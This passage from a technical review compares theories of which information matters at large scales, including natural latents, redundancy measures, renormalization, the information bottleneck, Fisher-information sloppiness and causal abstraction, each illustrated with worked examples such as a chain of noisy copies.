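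For the two ends of the chain, Gács and Körner's measure counts only the exact bit. Wyner's also includes the information in a hidden variable that explains the correlation between the noisy bits. He showed that the best such variable is a bit midway between them in noise. In a chain of ten steps, this is the noisy bit at link five.

| Copying steps | Gács–Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
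|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.531 | 1.873 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.320 | 1.742 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.008 | 1.149 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.0001 | 1.017 |

The values in the three columns get closer together but never become equal. They are equal exactly when the two parts have an exact natural latent. If one exists, it is both the largest redundant variable and the smallest mediator, and its entropy equals the mutual information. Conversely, if the largest redundant variable accounts for all the mutual information, the parts share no further information once it is known, so it is also a mediator.

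The Gács–Körner measure would drop from 1 to 0 if one in a million copies of the exact bit were wrong, because no variable with any uncertainty could then be computed exactly from both ends. Natural latents tolerate small errors, and one step of such copying adds a redundancy error of only about 0.00002 bits.

A largest exactly redundant variable always exists when the parts have finitely many values. The *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, from May 2025, offers a prize for settling whether a largest approximately redundant variable always exists too.

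Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources jointly carry about a third variable, the target, into a redundant part that both sources contain, a part unique to each, and a synergistic part available only from the two combined. For example, if a transmitter sends a one-bit message or its opposite depending on a coin toss, the information about the message is purely synergistic, because the transmitted bit and the toss reveal the message only together.

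Researchers have proposed many measures of the redundant part because no measure can have all the properties they want. *Partial information decomposition* (2024) analyses one, Blackwell redundancy, as an optimization problem. The aim is to extract from the sources a signal that predicts the target as well as possible without revealing which source it came from.

Blackwell redundancy differs from the redundancy of natural latents because the sources don't have to agree. If two friends report the same coin toss and each is independently wrong one time in ten, their reports are equally reliable, so the Blackwell redundancy is the information either report carries about the toss, 0.531 bits. The Gács–Körner measure for the two reports is zero. For the chain, let the target be the noisy bit at the start and the sources its copies at links 1 and 10. Since link 10 is a degraded version of link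 1, the redundancy is the information link 10 retains about the target, 0.008 bits. Blackwell redundancy declines smoothly with distance and has no cut-off.

Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that he had become interested in redundancy relative to a target but did not consider partial information decomposition useful for his purposes. It deals with a few variables at a time, and he doubts that any definition has the properties he wants in systems that small. He expected definitions to work better as the number of parts grows without limit. His answer is less convincing now that he and Lorell have built their translation theorem on just two parts. However, the theorem avoids the problem with small systems because it has no separate target and applies only when a natural latent exists.

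Physicists use redundancy to explain why the everyday world looks classical even though its parts obey quantum mechanics. According to quantum Darwinism, an object's surroundings, such as the light scattering off it, carry many copies of certain facts about the object, including its position. Observers who each catch a small fraction of the light therefore agree on where the object is. Physicists usually measure redundancy by counting the separate fragments of the environment that each supply nearly all the available information.

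Cao and Nussinov (2026), in *Redundancy from Subsystem Thermalization*, show that after an initial interaction broadcasts the information, redundancy can persist while the environment moves towards thermal equilibrium. This can happen even though molecular collisions in the environment might be expected to erase such records, as they erase most traces of the past of a gas in a sealed box.

Counting the fragments that contain the information is less strict than requiring every part to contain it. A dark corner of a room carries no record of where a lamp-lit object stands. If that corner is one of the parts, the object's position can't be a natural latent, whereas under fragment counting the corner just doesn't add to the count.

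### When natural latents exist and how to find them

Most pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. For one to exist, some function of X₁ must always equal some function of X₂, and the two parts must be independent given that shared value. In a table of joint probabilities, with the values of X₁ as rows and those of X₂ as columns, this means we can sort the rows and columns so that all the non-zero entries fall into separate blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent inside each block. The block label is the natural latent. These conditions combine the deterministic constraint of the Telephone Theorem with the requirement that nothing else connects the parts.

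*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a way to look for approximate natural latents. The method redraws all the parts in a single step, each from its distribution given the original values of the others, and uses the whole redrawn collection as the latent. If each original part combines a shared natural latent with its own independent noise, the redrawn parts preserve the shared information and replace the noise.

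If the system has at least three parts and some latent meets the conditions with small errors, the redrawn collection also meets them, with errors at most a fixed multiple as large. The factors in the bound are 9 and 7. A large error for the redrawn collection is therefore evidence that no good natural latent exists.

The post tests the method on 24 measurements of a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation 1. Each measurement has an error with standard deviation 0.5. The redundancy error here is how many more bits about the latent all the measurements provide than a single one does. It is 2.14 bits for the true quantity and 2.13 for the redrawn collection. The error is this large because one measurement reduces the variance of the true quantity from 1 to only 0.2, while all 24 reduce it to about 0.01. The theorem then implies that no latent for these 24 parts can have both errors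 below about 0.13 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping small parts into larger ones in such cases. Treating the measurements as two batches of 12 reduces the error to 0.49 bits, but more data won't reduce it much further. A second batch of equal size roughly halves the variance, which provides half a bit of information, whether the batches contain a dozen measurements or a million. Larger batches share more information in total, so the half-bit becomes a smaller fraction of it.

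The equivalent result for two parts had a troubled history. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They took a latent about which both parts contain nearly the same information, and redrew it from its distribution given only one of the parts. Their theorem bounded the redrawn latent's error at nine times the original's.

In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the theorem was false. The proof used an approximation for small differences between probabilities, which can fail badly for very unlikely values. In their first counterexample the error ratio was more than 10, and in a later one it grows without limit. Wentworth and Lorell responded that the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory.

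They soon recovered the result in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, using a different measure of error. Their usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can become very large when one distribution gives almost no probability to an outcome that is possible under the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds one bit, so very unlikely outcomes can't dominate it.

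The failed theorem was a step in a larger proof about two kinds of natural latent. In a reader's example, the temperature of a room affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. If the mirror and the skin carry the same information about the temperature, and are independent once the temperature is known, then the temperature is a natural latent in a looser, stochastic sense. The mirror and the skin each show only roughly whether the temperature is above or below some threshold, and that coarser fact is a natural latent in the strict sense.

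*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* was meant to prove that whenever two parts have a stochastic natural latent, they also have a strict one with comparable errors. The proof failed because it relied on the step that Gillen and Harwood refuted. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it, but they published a new proof in August 2026. The translation theorem was unaffected, because it assumes the strict conditions and its proof needs only the short inequality above. The new result makes the theorem apply more widely, because it implies that models with looser latents also have strict ones.

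Parts may have no natural latent when only some of them share a piece of information. Suppose that three parts all carry one random bit and that the first two also carry a second bit. The three have no natural latent, because any mediator must include the second bit, which the third part doesn't contain. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation handles such cases by using a separate latent for each group of parts, so that the first bit belongs to all three and the second only to the pair. This is meant to let someone who needs only a few of the parts look up the latents relevant to them and ignore the rest.

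## Renormalization: distance as length scale

The Telephone Theorem and natural latents both separate information that survives from information that doesn't. Neither ranks the information that fades, although some of it may fade far more slowly than the rest. The renormalization group, a technique from physics, provides such a ranking. Physicists look at a whole system more and more coarsely and track how its description changes, rather than following a message from one place to another.

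Each round of renormalization has two steps. Coarse-graining replaces many detailed variables with fewer, coarser ones and averages over the details the coarser ones leave unspecified. Rescaling then shrinks all distances so that the new variables are as close together as the old ones were. The result is often a system of the same kind with different interaction strengths, so the two steps can be repeated. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate course in quantum mechanics, describes the renormalization group as a semigroup of scale transformations. In a semigroup, any two transformations combine into another (doubling the scale twice quadruples it), but a transformation need not have an inverse.

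### Removing every second bit

The chain of noisy copies is a famous system in disguise. The Ising model is a simplified magnet made of spins, each of which is +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins tend to agree. In one dimension, the probability of a row of spins x₀, x₁, x₂, … is proportional to

exp[K(x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + …)],

where the coupling K measures how strongly neighbours tend to agree. Neighbours differ with probability 1/(1 + e²ᴷ), which is 0.1 when K = ln 3, or about 1.10. The correlation between neighbours is u = tanh K, which is then 0.8, as in the chain.

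The simplest coarse-graining, decimation, removes every second bit. The derivation in *Dynamical quantum phase transitions* (2015) takes only a few lines. Since x₀x₁ is either +1 or −1, the factor exp(Kx₀x₁) equals cosh K times (1 + u x₀x₁). To remove x₁, we add up the two cases x₁ = +1 and x₁ = −1:

Σ (1 + u x₀x₁)(1 + u x₁x₂) = 2(1 + u² x₀x₂).

The terms that contain a single x₁ cancel, so the remaining bits form another chain of the same kind, in which neighbours have correlation u² instead of u.

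| Rounds | Original links between neighbours | Correlation | Chance that neighbours differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.640 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.410 | 0.295 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.168 | 0.416 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.028 | 0.486 |

This calculation is exact and introduces no new kinds of interaction (*Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning*, 2018). The correlation length, the distance over which the correlation falls by a factor of e, starts at about 4.5 links and halves with each round.

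These are the correlations the chain always had at 2, 4, 8 and 16 links. But the rule that u becomes u² applies to every such chain, whatever its noise. If u is less than 1, repeated squaring drives it toward zero, so at a large enough scale all noisy chains look like independent coin tosses.

### Fixed points and relevance

A fixed point is a system that a round leaves unchanged. For the chain, this requires u = u², so the fixed points are independent coin tosses (u = 0) and perfect copying (u = 1). The exact bit in the earlier example is at the second fixed point.

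Small deviations shrink near the fixed point u = 0 and grow near the other, u = 1. Near u = 0, squaring reduces a correlation of 0.01 to 0.0001 in one round. Near u = 1, a small error probability ε becomes 2ε(1 − ε), almost double. If one copy in a million is wrong, then after 19 rounds, or about half a million links, neighbours differ roughly a third of the time.

In general, suppose each round enlarges the length scale by a factor b. Close to a fixed point, we can usually describe any small departure from it by a few numbers g, each of which a round multiplies by a constant:

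g′ = bʸ g.

The factor has to be a power of b because enlarging the scale by 2 and then by 3 must have the same effect as enlarging it by 6. In the standard classification, given in Olbrich's (2007) lecture slides on complex systems, g is relevant if it grows (y positive), irrelevant if it fades (y negative), and marginal if y is zero. Whether a marginal g grows or fades depends on smaller effects that this equation leaves out.

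Copying error doubles when b = 2, so it is relevant at the perfect-copying fixed point, with y = 1. *A Markov chain approach to renormalization group transformations* (2012) proves that a small bias towards one spin value has the same exponent there. Whether a quantity is relevant depends on the fixed point. Near the fixed point of independent coin tosses, for example, the correlation between neighbours is irrelevant.

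### Why different systems look alike

A random walk shows all three cases. A particle makes many independent hops drawn from the same distribution. We coarse-grain by treating each pair of hops as one, then rescale by dividing all distances by √2, the factor by which the typical spread has grown.

Statisticians describe the shape of such a distribution with a series of numbers called cumulants. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are. When independent hops combine, their cumulants add, so pairing the hops doubles every cumulant. Dividing distances by √2 then divides the kth cumulant by 2ᵏᐟ², so the two steps together multiply it by 2¹⁻ᵏᐟ².

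| Cumulant of the hop | Factor per round | y | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (drift) | 1.41 | 1 | Relevant |
| Second (variance) | 1 | 0 | Marginal |
| Third | 0.71 | −1 | Irrelevant |
| Fourth | 0.50 | −2 | Irrelevant |

After many rounds, only the drift and the variance matter, and the distribution approaches a normal curve. This is the central limit theorem in the language of renormalization. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two clouds of particles. The hops come from a triangular distribution in one cloud and a square one in the other, with the same mean and spread. The clouds have different shapes after one hop but become nearly indistinguishable after several.

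Physicists call this universality: systems with different details behave alike at large scales because the differences between them are irrelevant. The most famous cases involve critical points, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetization. The Ising model on a two-dimensional grid has a critical point where patches of agreeing spins occur in all sizes. Only the magnetic field and the temperature's distance from its critical value are relevant there. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues note that the model's critical statistics also describe density fluctuations at the point where a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable, and composition fluctuations where two liquids begin to mix.

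At a critical point, each local quantity has a scaling dimension Δ, which measures how fast its correlations weaken with distance. The correlation between its values at two points a distance r apart is proportional to r^(−2Δ). In the two-dimensional Ising model, the magnetization, or the value of a spin, has Δ = 1/8. The energy, which depends on whether neighbouring spins agree, has Δ = 1. If the distance grows a thousandfold, the correlation in magnetization falls to 18% of what it was, and the correlation in energy falls to one millionth.

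The scaling dimension also determines the exponent. Suppose a weak influence of strength g acts on the quantity at every site of a d-dimensional system. A block with sides of length b contains bᵈ such contributions, while the quantity weakens by a factor of bᐃ. So g grows by a factor of bᵈ⁻ᐃ, and y = d − Δ. A quantity with a smaller scaling dimension is therefore more relevant. The formula gives y = 15/8 for the magnetic field, which acts on the magnetization, and y = 1 for the temperature, which acts on the energy.

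An irrelevant quantity isn't always negligible. Physicists call a quantity dangerously irrelevant if it fades under coarse-graining but some large-scale property still depends on its not being zero. For example, in a magnet with more than four dimensions, the term that limits the magnetization fades, but without it the theory would predict an infinite magnetization.

### Choosing the coarse variable by its information

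Whoever applies renormalization has to choose the coarse variables. *Universality in Non-Equilibrium Quantum Systems* (2020) argues that the choice hardly matters as long as it is physically reasonable. Keeping every third bit of the chain, for example, turns u into u³ and leads to the same two fixed points.

In the two-dimensional Ising model, however, decimation immediately creates interactions between distant spins and among many spins at once. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018) report in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* that decimation has no non-trivial fixed point in this model. An older method works better. It divides the grid into two-by-two blocks, as Leo Kadanoff proposed in the 1960s, and replaces each block with the majority value of its spins.

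Physicists usually find a good coarse variable by intuition, but Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed a general rule. They divide the system into a small block, a buffer around it and the environment beyond the buffer. The coarse variable is the function of the block, among those of a given size, that carries the most information about the environment. The buffer keeps short-range correlations from affecting the choice.

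The block corresponds to X in Wentworth's predictive condition, the buffer to X's nearby set and the environment to X_far. Unlike Wentworth, Koch-Janusz and Ringel fix the size of the summary and keep as much information as will fit.

They trained a neural network to find such variables from samples of a system's states, without giving it the equations. For a two-by-two block of Ising spins and one coarse bit, the network gave all four spins equal weight, which is Kadanoff's majority rule. In systems of 128 by 128 spins, they located the critical temperature to within 1% using up to four rounds of coarse-graining. They estimated the exponent that governs the growth of the correlation length near that temperature as 1.0 ± 0.15. Its exact value is 1.

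A harder test used dominoes that cover a grid so that each site belongs to exactly one domino. The right coarse variables for this system behave like the components of an electric field and look nothing like dominoes. Physicists already knew this from a subtle mathematical argument, and the network found the variables from the samples. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then added pairs of strongly linked spins that had no connection to the dominoes or to the other pairs. These spins formed an obvious regular pattern, but the network gave them no weight because they carried no information past the buffer.

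The method still leaves several choices to the researcher, including the shape of the blocks, the width of the buffer, and the number and type of coarse variables.

### What a perfect summary would guarantee

Lenggenhager and colleagues proved that this rule also tends to keep the coarse system simple. If every coarse variable keeps all the information that its block has about the environment, interactions between the coarse variables reach no further than those between the original blocks.

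Suppose that, in one dimension, each block interacts only with the blocks next to it. Given the state of one block, the environments to its left and right are independent. A perfect coarse variable gives the same forecasts about the environment as the full block, so the two environments are also independent given the coarse variable alone. The coarse variables on either side depend only on their own blocks, so they too are independent given the middle one. An interaction that skipped the middle variable would generally break this independence. In higher dimensions, a wall of coarse variables replaces the single one.

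A perfect coarse variable therefore mediates between the two environments, in the sense used for natural latents. It need not be redundant, because neither environment has to determine it.

Perfect coarse variables are rare when their size is fixed in advance. Suppose the chain has u = 0.8 and each block of two bits is replaced by one bit, with a buffer of one bit on each side. The block has 0.561 bits of information about the environment. Decimation, which keeps one of the two bits, retains 0.439 bits of this information, and the majority rule, with a coin toss to settle ties, retains 0.431 bits. The relative gap is wider when the spins interact weakly. At K = 0.1, the coupling that Lenggenhager and colleagues use in their plots, the majority rule retains only about 60% as much information as decimation.

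Lenggenhager and colleagues attribute the loss to the fact that the sum of two spins has three possible values, which a single bit cannot record. For the weakly coupled chain, they also calculated the interactions produced by a family of coarse-graining rules. The rules that retained the most information produced almost no long-range or many-spin interactions. In a small model of a two-dimensional block, however, the majority of four spins retained more information than any one or two of them, which fits the majority rule's success on the grid. They have no general proof that retaining more information always makes the interactions simpler.

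By this count, decimation loses 0.12 bits per block, yet the remaining bits still interact only with their neighbours. Perfection is therefore sufficient but not necessary for simple interactions. How much a coarse-graining loses also depends on how we group the variables. *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (Chen, 2026) treats decimation of the Ising chain as preserving all correlations. When decimation removes the middle of three successive bits, the outer two still carry all the information that the three had about the rest of the chain. Redrawing the middle bit given its neighbours then restores the original probabilities, as one step of Wentworth's resampling would.

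Chen also shows that a system can become trivial under renormalization while distant parts remain linked in a way that the region between them does not explain. Chen measures this link by the information that two regions share once the buffer between them is known. In one of the models, a variant of an Ising model by Freeman Dyson, no fixed length describes how fast this information falls as the buffer widens, at any temperature above zero. Yet renormalization, which Chen carries out exactly, reduces the model to independent coin tosses. Long-range interactions can weaken with every round, and so be irrelevant, even though they connect the two sides of any buffer. A simple large-scale description therefore doesn't guarantee that a modest buffer will act as a Markov blanket.

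### The first thing worth keeping

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, connected information about the environment to the exponents directly. They used the information bottleneck, a method of compression that puts a price on information instead of fixing the size of the summary. For a block V, its environment E and a compressed variable H, the aim is to minimize

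I(V;H) − β I(H;E).

The first term is the amount of information that H keeps about the block, and the second rewards information about the environment. β is the most bits about the block that H should keep to gain one bit about the environment. When β is small, the best choice is to keep nothing. Once β reaches a critical value, keeping some information becomes worthwhile, and Gordon and colleagues worked out which information H should keep at that point.

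The system lies on a long cylinder of circumference L. The block is one section of the cylinder, the environment is another, and a buffer of length L_B separates them. Because interactions are short-range, all influence between the block and the environment has to cross the buffer slice by slice, as in the Telephone Theorem. On a wide cylinder at a critical point, each slice multiplies the influence of a quantity with scaling dimension Δ by exp(−2πΔ/L).

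If one quantity is more relevant than all the others, a long enough buffer suppresses everything else. The probability of the block's state v, given the environment's state e, is then approximately

P(v|e) = P(v)[1 + ε r_v r_e], with ε = exp(−2πΔL_B/L).

Here r_v is a single number that measures the most relevant quantity at the edge of the block, and r_e does the same for the environment. (Both have mean 0 and variance 1.) The block's state enters this formula only through r_v, apart from its own probability, so the best compression depends on nothing else. Keeping something becomes worthwhile when β reaches 1/ε², which means that the deciding factor is

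ε² = exp(−4πΔL_B/L).

For the critical two-dimensional Ising model with a buffer twice as long as the circumference, the magnetization has a factor of exp(−π), or about 0.043, and the energy has a factor of exp(−8π), or about 10⁻¹¹. The magnetization therefore becomes worth keeping when a bit of information about the environment is worth about 23 bits of storage. The energy by itself would become worth keeping only when that bit is worth about 80 billion bits of storage.

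The same calculation works for the noisy chain, where each link multiplies the influence of the starting bit by 0.8. Over n links, ε² is 0.64ⁿ. If the environment begins at link ten, the noisy bit is worth keeping once β exceeds about 87. The exact bit doesn't fade, so it is worth keeping once β exceeds 1. β thus replaces the tolerance that the predictive condition needed, but someone still has to choose its value.

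Gordon and colleagues tested the prediction on the critical two-dimensional Ising model, using a cylinder only three sites around and one compressed bit. They solved the compression problem numerically from the probabilities of the system's states. The bit was random until the trade-off parameter passed its predicted value, after which it followed the magnetization at the edge of the block, in close agreement with the formula. This is good evidence for the compression formula, which holds for a cylinder of any width as long as the buffer is much longer than the circumference. The experiment tests the link with scaling dimensions less directly, because slices follow the exponential rule above only when the cylinder is wide.

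The result also shows how renormalization differs from the Telephone Theorem. If the buffer grows without limit while the circumference stays fixed, ε tends to zero for both the magnetization and the energy. No information survives in that limit, so the theorem's summary is empty. Renormalization still ranks the magnetization far above the energy, because the magnetization fades more slowly.

### Distance between models

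Many systems have no useful notion of length. Two neighboring genes on a chromosome, for example, may be unrelated. Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, show that compression can supply a substitute for length when all the variables are normally distributed. Two optimal compressions in a row are then equivalent to one optimal compression, whose value of β/(β − 1) is the product of the other two values, just as scale factors b multiply. For example, two compressions at β = 2 have a factor of 2 each, so together they have a factor of 4, the same as one compression at β = 4/3.

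However, the researcher has to replace the distant environment with a chosen variable that the compression should preserve information about. That choice determines which features count as large-scale, and these features need not correspond to long wavelengths. The restriction to normal distributions also rules out the more interesting kinds of critical point.

Another approach measures the distance between models of a system instead of the distance between its parts. Two models are close if it takes a lot of data to tell them apart. For a model that assigns probability p(x|θ) to data x, where θ is a list of parameters, the Fisher information matrix is

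g_μν = Σ p(x|θ) (∂ log p/∂θ_μ)(∂ log p/∂θ_ν),

with the sum running over all possible data. The squared distance between two nearby models is ds² = Σ g_μν dθ_μ dθ_ν, where dθ is the difference in their parameters. This is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, measured with natural logarithms. By Chentsov's theorem, which *Functional Renormalization for Random Matrix Theory* (2026) cites, this is the only such metric that stays the same when we replace the data by a summary that keeps everything the data contain about the parameters.

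For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the Fisher information of one flip is 1/[p(1 − p)]. The distance between biases of 0.50 and 0.51 is then about 0.02, and the distance between 0.01 and 0.02 is about 0.08. The number of flips needed to tell two coins apart is roughly one divided by the squared distance, so the first pair takes about 2,500 flips and the second about 140.

When a model has many parameters, the matrix also shows which combinations of them matter. Researchers call a combination stiff if changing it alters the predictions a lot, and sloppy if changing it makes almost no difference. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) gives the simple example of a sum of exponential decays with unknown rates. A slightly slower decay in one term can compensate for a slightly faster one in another, so the data constrain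 the total well but the individual rates badly.

### How hops become diffusion

Machta and colleagues worked this out for a random walk on a line of sites. Seven parameters give the rates at which a particle stays where it is or hops up to three sites left or right. After one hop, each parameter can be measured separately from the distribution of particles, so all directions in parameter space are equally stiff. After many hops, some directions are much stiffer than others. The stiffest combination of parameters is the rate at which particles appear or disappear, followed by the drift and then the diffusion constant, which measures how fast the particles spread. The remaining combinations become steadily harder to measure.

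The cumulants explain why. If we observe the position of one particle after t hops, the Fisher information about the kth cumulant of a single hop is approximately

t²⁻ᵏ/(k! σ²ᵏ),

where σ² is the variance of a hop. Between 10 hops and 1,000, the information about the drift grows a hundredfold and the information about the variance stays the same. The information about the third cumulant falls by a factor of 100, and about the fourth by a factor of 10,000. Each doubling of t multiplies the information by the square of the factor in the table of cumulants above. For the random walk, then, relevant parameters are the ones that become easier to measure at larger scales, and irrelevant parameters are the ones that become harder.

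The exact rates depend on the measurement. Machta and colleagues assume that an observer measures the density of particles at every site with a fixed error. As the particles spread out, their density falls and becomes harder to measure, so even the diffusion constant becomes less certain with time, although the order of importance remains the same.

They also tested the Ising model on a 64 by 64 grid of spins at the critical point, with 13 parameters: the magnetic field and 12 couplings between nearby spins. An observer sees all the spins at first, then only those on one colour of a checkerboard, and then ever sparser subsets. The two relevant combinations of parameters, which set the field and the temperature, remained almost as easy to measure. The Fisher information about the others fell by a factor of roughly 2, 4 or 8 at each step, depending on their exponents. Removing spins from view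 can never add information, so a combination is relevant here if the information about it stays nearly constant as information about the others shrinks.

The noisy chain shows the limits of this pattern. Suppose we observe many independent pairs of bits, each pair n links apart, and want to estimate u. The Fisher information per pair is

(n uⁿ⁻¹)²/(1 − u²ⁿ).

At u = 0.8, this is 2.8 for adjacent bits, rises to 5.0 at four links, and falls to 1.8 at ten links and 0.08 at twenty. Small errors accumulate along the chain, which at first makes the error rate easier to measure. Beyond the correlation length of about 4.5 links, the bits are close to independent and carry less and less information about the error rate. Machta and colleagues likewise note that relevant parameters dominate only while the correlation length exceeds the scale of observation.

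### What can replace a length scale

Neither of these examples needed a length scale to define the Fisher distance. Transtrum and colleagues describe a 48-parameter model of a cell signalling pathway, made up of 29 differential equations. Researchers reduced it to 12 parameters and 6 equations by repeatedly removing the least important combination of parameters, and the smaller model fit the same data and made the same predictions.

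Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023), in *Bayesian Renormalization*, use the amount of data as a scale. With N observations, nobody can reliably distinguish models that are much closer than 1/√N. If we run statistical inference backwards, discarding observations one by one, this distance grows and more models become indistinguishable. The sloppiest combinations of parameters drop out first, much as the finest details do in ordinary renormalization. The two procedures coincide when the resolution of a physical instrument limits the data. Berman and colleagues contrast this with adding noise to a system, which also destroys information but in no particular order. They tried the method on a small neural network.

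Stiffness is an imperfect substitute for length because it depends on the parameters' units. Transtrum and colleagues point out that changing one rate from hertz to kilohertz multiplies its row and column in the matrix by 1,000, although no prediction changes. A suitable change of parameters can even make all directions equally stiff. The way distances shrink under coarse-graining does not depend on the choice of parameters, so *Information loss under coarse-graining* (2017) suggests identifying relevant directions as those that do not contract. This method only works if a coarse-graining is already available.

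Many sloppy models also have no natural cutoff between important and unimportant parameter combinations, because each combination matters less than the one before by a roughly constant factor. Quinn and colleagues add that many of these models lack the self-similarity of renormalizable systems, whose coarse versions are models of the same kind. Without self-similarity, there may be no fixed points or exponents to explain why different systems behave alike.

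The biggest difference is what the theory compresses. *Invariance before structure* (2026) separates compression of a system's states from compression of its parameters. Compressing states means finding a function of the current state that predicts what we care about, as Wentworth's condition and the information bottleneck do. Compressing parameters means finding the few combinations of parameters that control behaviour. In the chain, the error rate is a parameter and the value of the first bit is part of the state. Knowing the error rate exactly gives no information about whether the first bit was 0 or 1.

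The two kinds of compression overlap when a parameter is itself unknown. For example, the bias of Carol's coin is both a parameter of the flips and a hidden variable behind them. If several large parts of a system each provide enough data to estimate a stiff parameter, that parameter is approximately redundant across the parts, whereas a sloppy parameter is not. Stiff parameters are therefore plausible candidates for natural latents, if they also account for most of the dependence between the parts.

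In every version, which information is relevant depends on which data we intend to collect. Machta and colleagues remark that we could not infer a water molecule's bond angle from measurements of diffusion, and would not need it to predict diffusion. But the angle strongly affects the light the molecule absorbs, so the same parameter is sloppy when we measure diffusion and stiff when we measure absorption.

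## Causal abstraction: relevance as the effect of interventions

The theories so far define relevance by what an observer could learn. Someone who wants to change a system needs to know which details would affect things elsewhere if they were changed, and information alone is not enough to determine that. In the chain of noisy copies, link 1 carries 0.531 bits about the starting bit, but setting link 1 by hand does not change the starting bit.

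Causal abstraction defines relevance by the effects of interventions. A simple model of a detailed system is good to the extent that it predicts these effects.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable it explains. The equation gives the variable's value in terms of other variables and of outside influences, which the model treats as random. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window:

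B₁ = E₁, B₂ = E₂, L = OR(B₁, B₂, E₃).

B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb is on, and L records whether the room is light. The outside influences E₁, E₂ and E₃ are independent fair coin tosses, and E₃ stands for daylight. The room is light with probability 7/8. Removing the first bulb replaces the equation B₁ = E₁ with B₁ = 0, which lowers the probability to 3/4. Removing both bulbs lowers it to 1/2.

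Rubenstein and colleagues also attach a list of allowed interventions to each model. If someone can remove the bulbs in this room but cannot reach the light switch, the list contains only removals.

### Two routes to the same answer

Let τ be a function that summarizes each state X of the detailed model as a state Y of the simple one. Let ω be a function that translates each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. The simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed model if

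P[τ(X) | do(i)] = P[Y | do(ω(i))]

for every allowed intervention i. On the left, we intervene on the detailed model and then summarize the result. On the right, we summarize the intervention and then perform it on the simple model. Both routes must give the same probabilities.

Every intervention on the simple model must also have at least one counterpart in the detailed model, so that it corresponds to something people could do. The translation must preserve the order in which interventions build on one another. Someone who has removed the first bulb can then remove the second without undoing anything, so the matching interventions on the simple model must build on one another in the same way.

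Suppose a single variable B summarizes the two bulbs and is 1 if either bulb is on. Without any intervention, B is 1 with probability 3/4. Removing both bulbs has the same effect as setting B to 0. Removing only the first bulb makes B equal to 1 with probability 1/2. No intervention on the model with only B can reproduce this, because setting B fixes its value and leaving it alone gives 3/4. This model is therefore an exact transformation of the two-bulb model if the only intervention allowed is removing both bulbs together, but not if removing just one is also allowed.

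Averages can also work as causal variables. For example, four heaters might warm two rooms, with each unit of a heater's output adding one degree in total, split between the rooms in any proportion. The average temperature then rises by two degrees for each one-unit rise in average output, whichever heaters supply it. Rubenstein and colleagues prove the general result for linear systems in which every cause has the same total effect on the variables downstream. Each allowed intervention must set all the causes, all the effects, or both.

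### Total cholesterol

Doctors once treated the total amount of cholesterol in the blood as an important cause of heart disease. To test this, researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered the total. Rubenstein and colleagues report that a higher total led to more heart disease in some experiments and to less in others. The total combines LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease, with HDL cholesterol, which lowers it.

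With invented numbers, suppose that

risk = 2 × LDL − HDL.

A diet that results in 130 of LDL and 70 of HDL gives a total cholesterol of 200 and a risk of 190. A diet that results in 100 of each gives the same total but a risk of 100. A simple model in which risk depends only on the total must predict the same risk for both diets, so it cannot be an exact transformation, and the total is not a sound causal variable. The combination 2 × LDL − HDL is sound because any two diets with the same value of it lead to the same risk.

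Total cholesterol becomes a sound abstraction if we restrict the allowed interventions. If everyone's HDL stays at 70 and the diets change only LDL, the risk is 2 × total − 210, so each extra unit of cholesterol raises it by 2. If LDL stays at 100 and the diets change only HDL, the risk is 300 − total, so each extra unit lowers it by 1. If one group of researchers used only the first kind of diet and another used only the second, both would find a consistent effect of total cholesterol, but in opposite directions.

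The definition of an exact transformation does not refer to distance, which the other theories use to determine what is relevant. Relevance here depends instead on the list of allowed interventions and the grouping of variables, both of which people choose. Rubenstein and colleagues note that they have no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a given model.

A system can have many exact transformations. In the chain that carries an exact bit and a noisy one, neither kind of bit affects the other, so a model that keeps only the exact bits is an exact transformation, and so is a model that keeps only the noisy bits. The noisy chain after decimation is another, as long as nobody intervenes on the bits that decimation removes. Unlike the Telephone Theorem, causal abstraction does not single out information that lasts.

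### Ruling out accidental matches

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that exact transformations are too easy to find. Any two models, say of a toaster and of the weather, are exact transformations of each other if each has only one set of outside influences with nonzero probability and no interventions are allowed. A function that sends every state of one model to the single state that occurs in the other satisfies the condition, and such a function exists in both directions.

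Their first repair is to require the match for every probability distribution over the outside influences. They call the result a uniform transformation. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids the problem by treating the effects of interventions as basic objects instead of deriving them from equations, and by requiring consistency independently of the probabilities.

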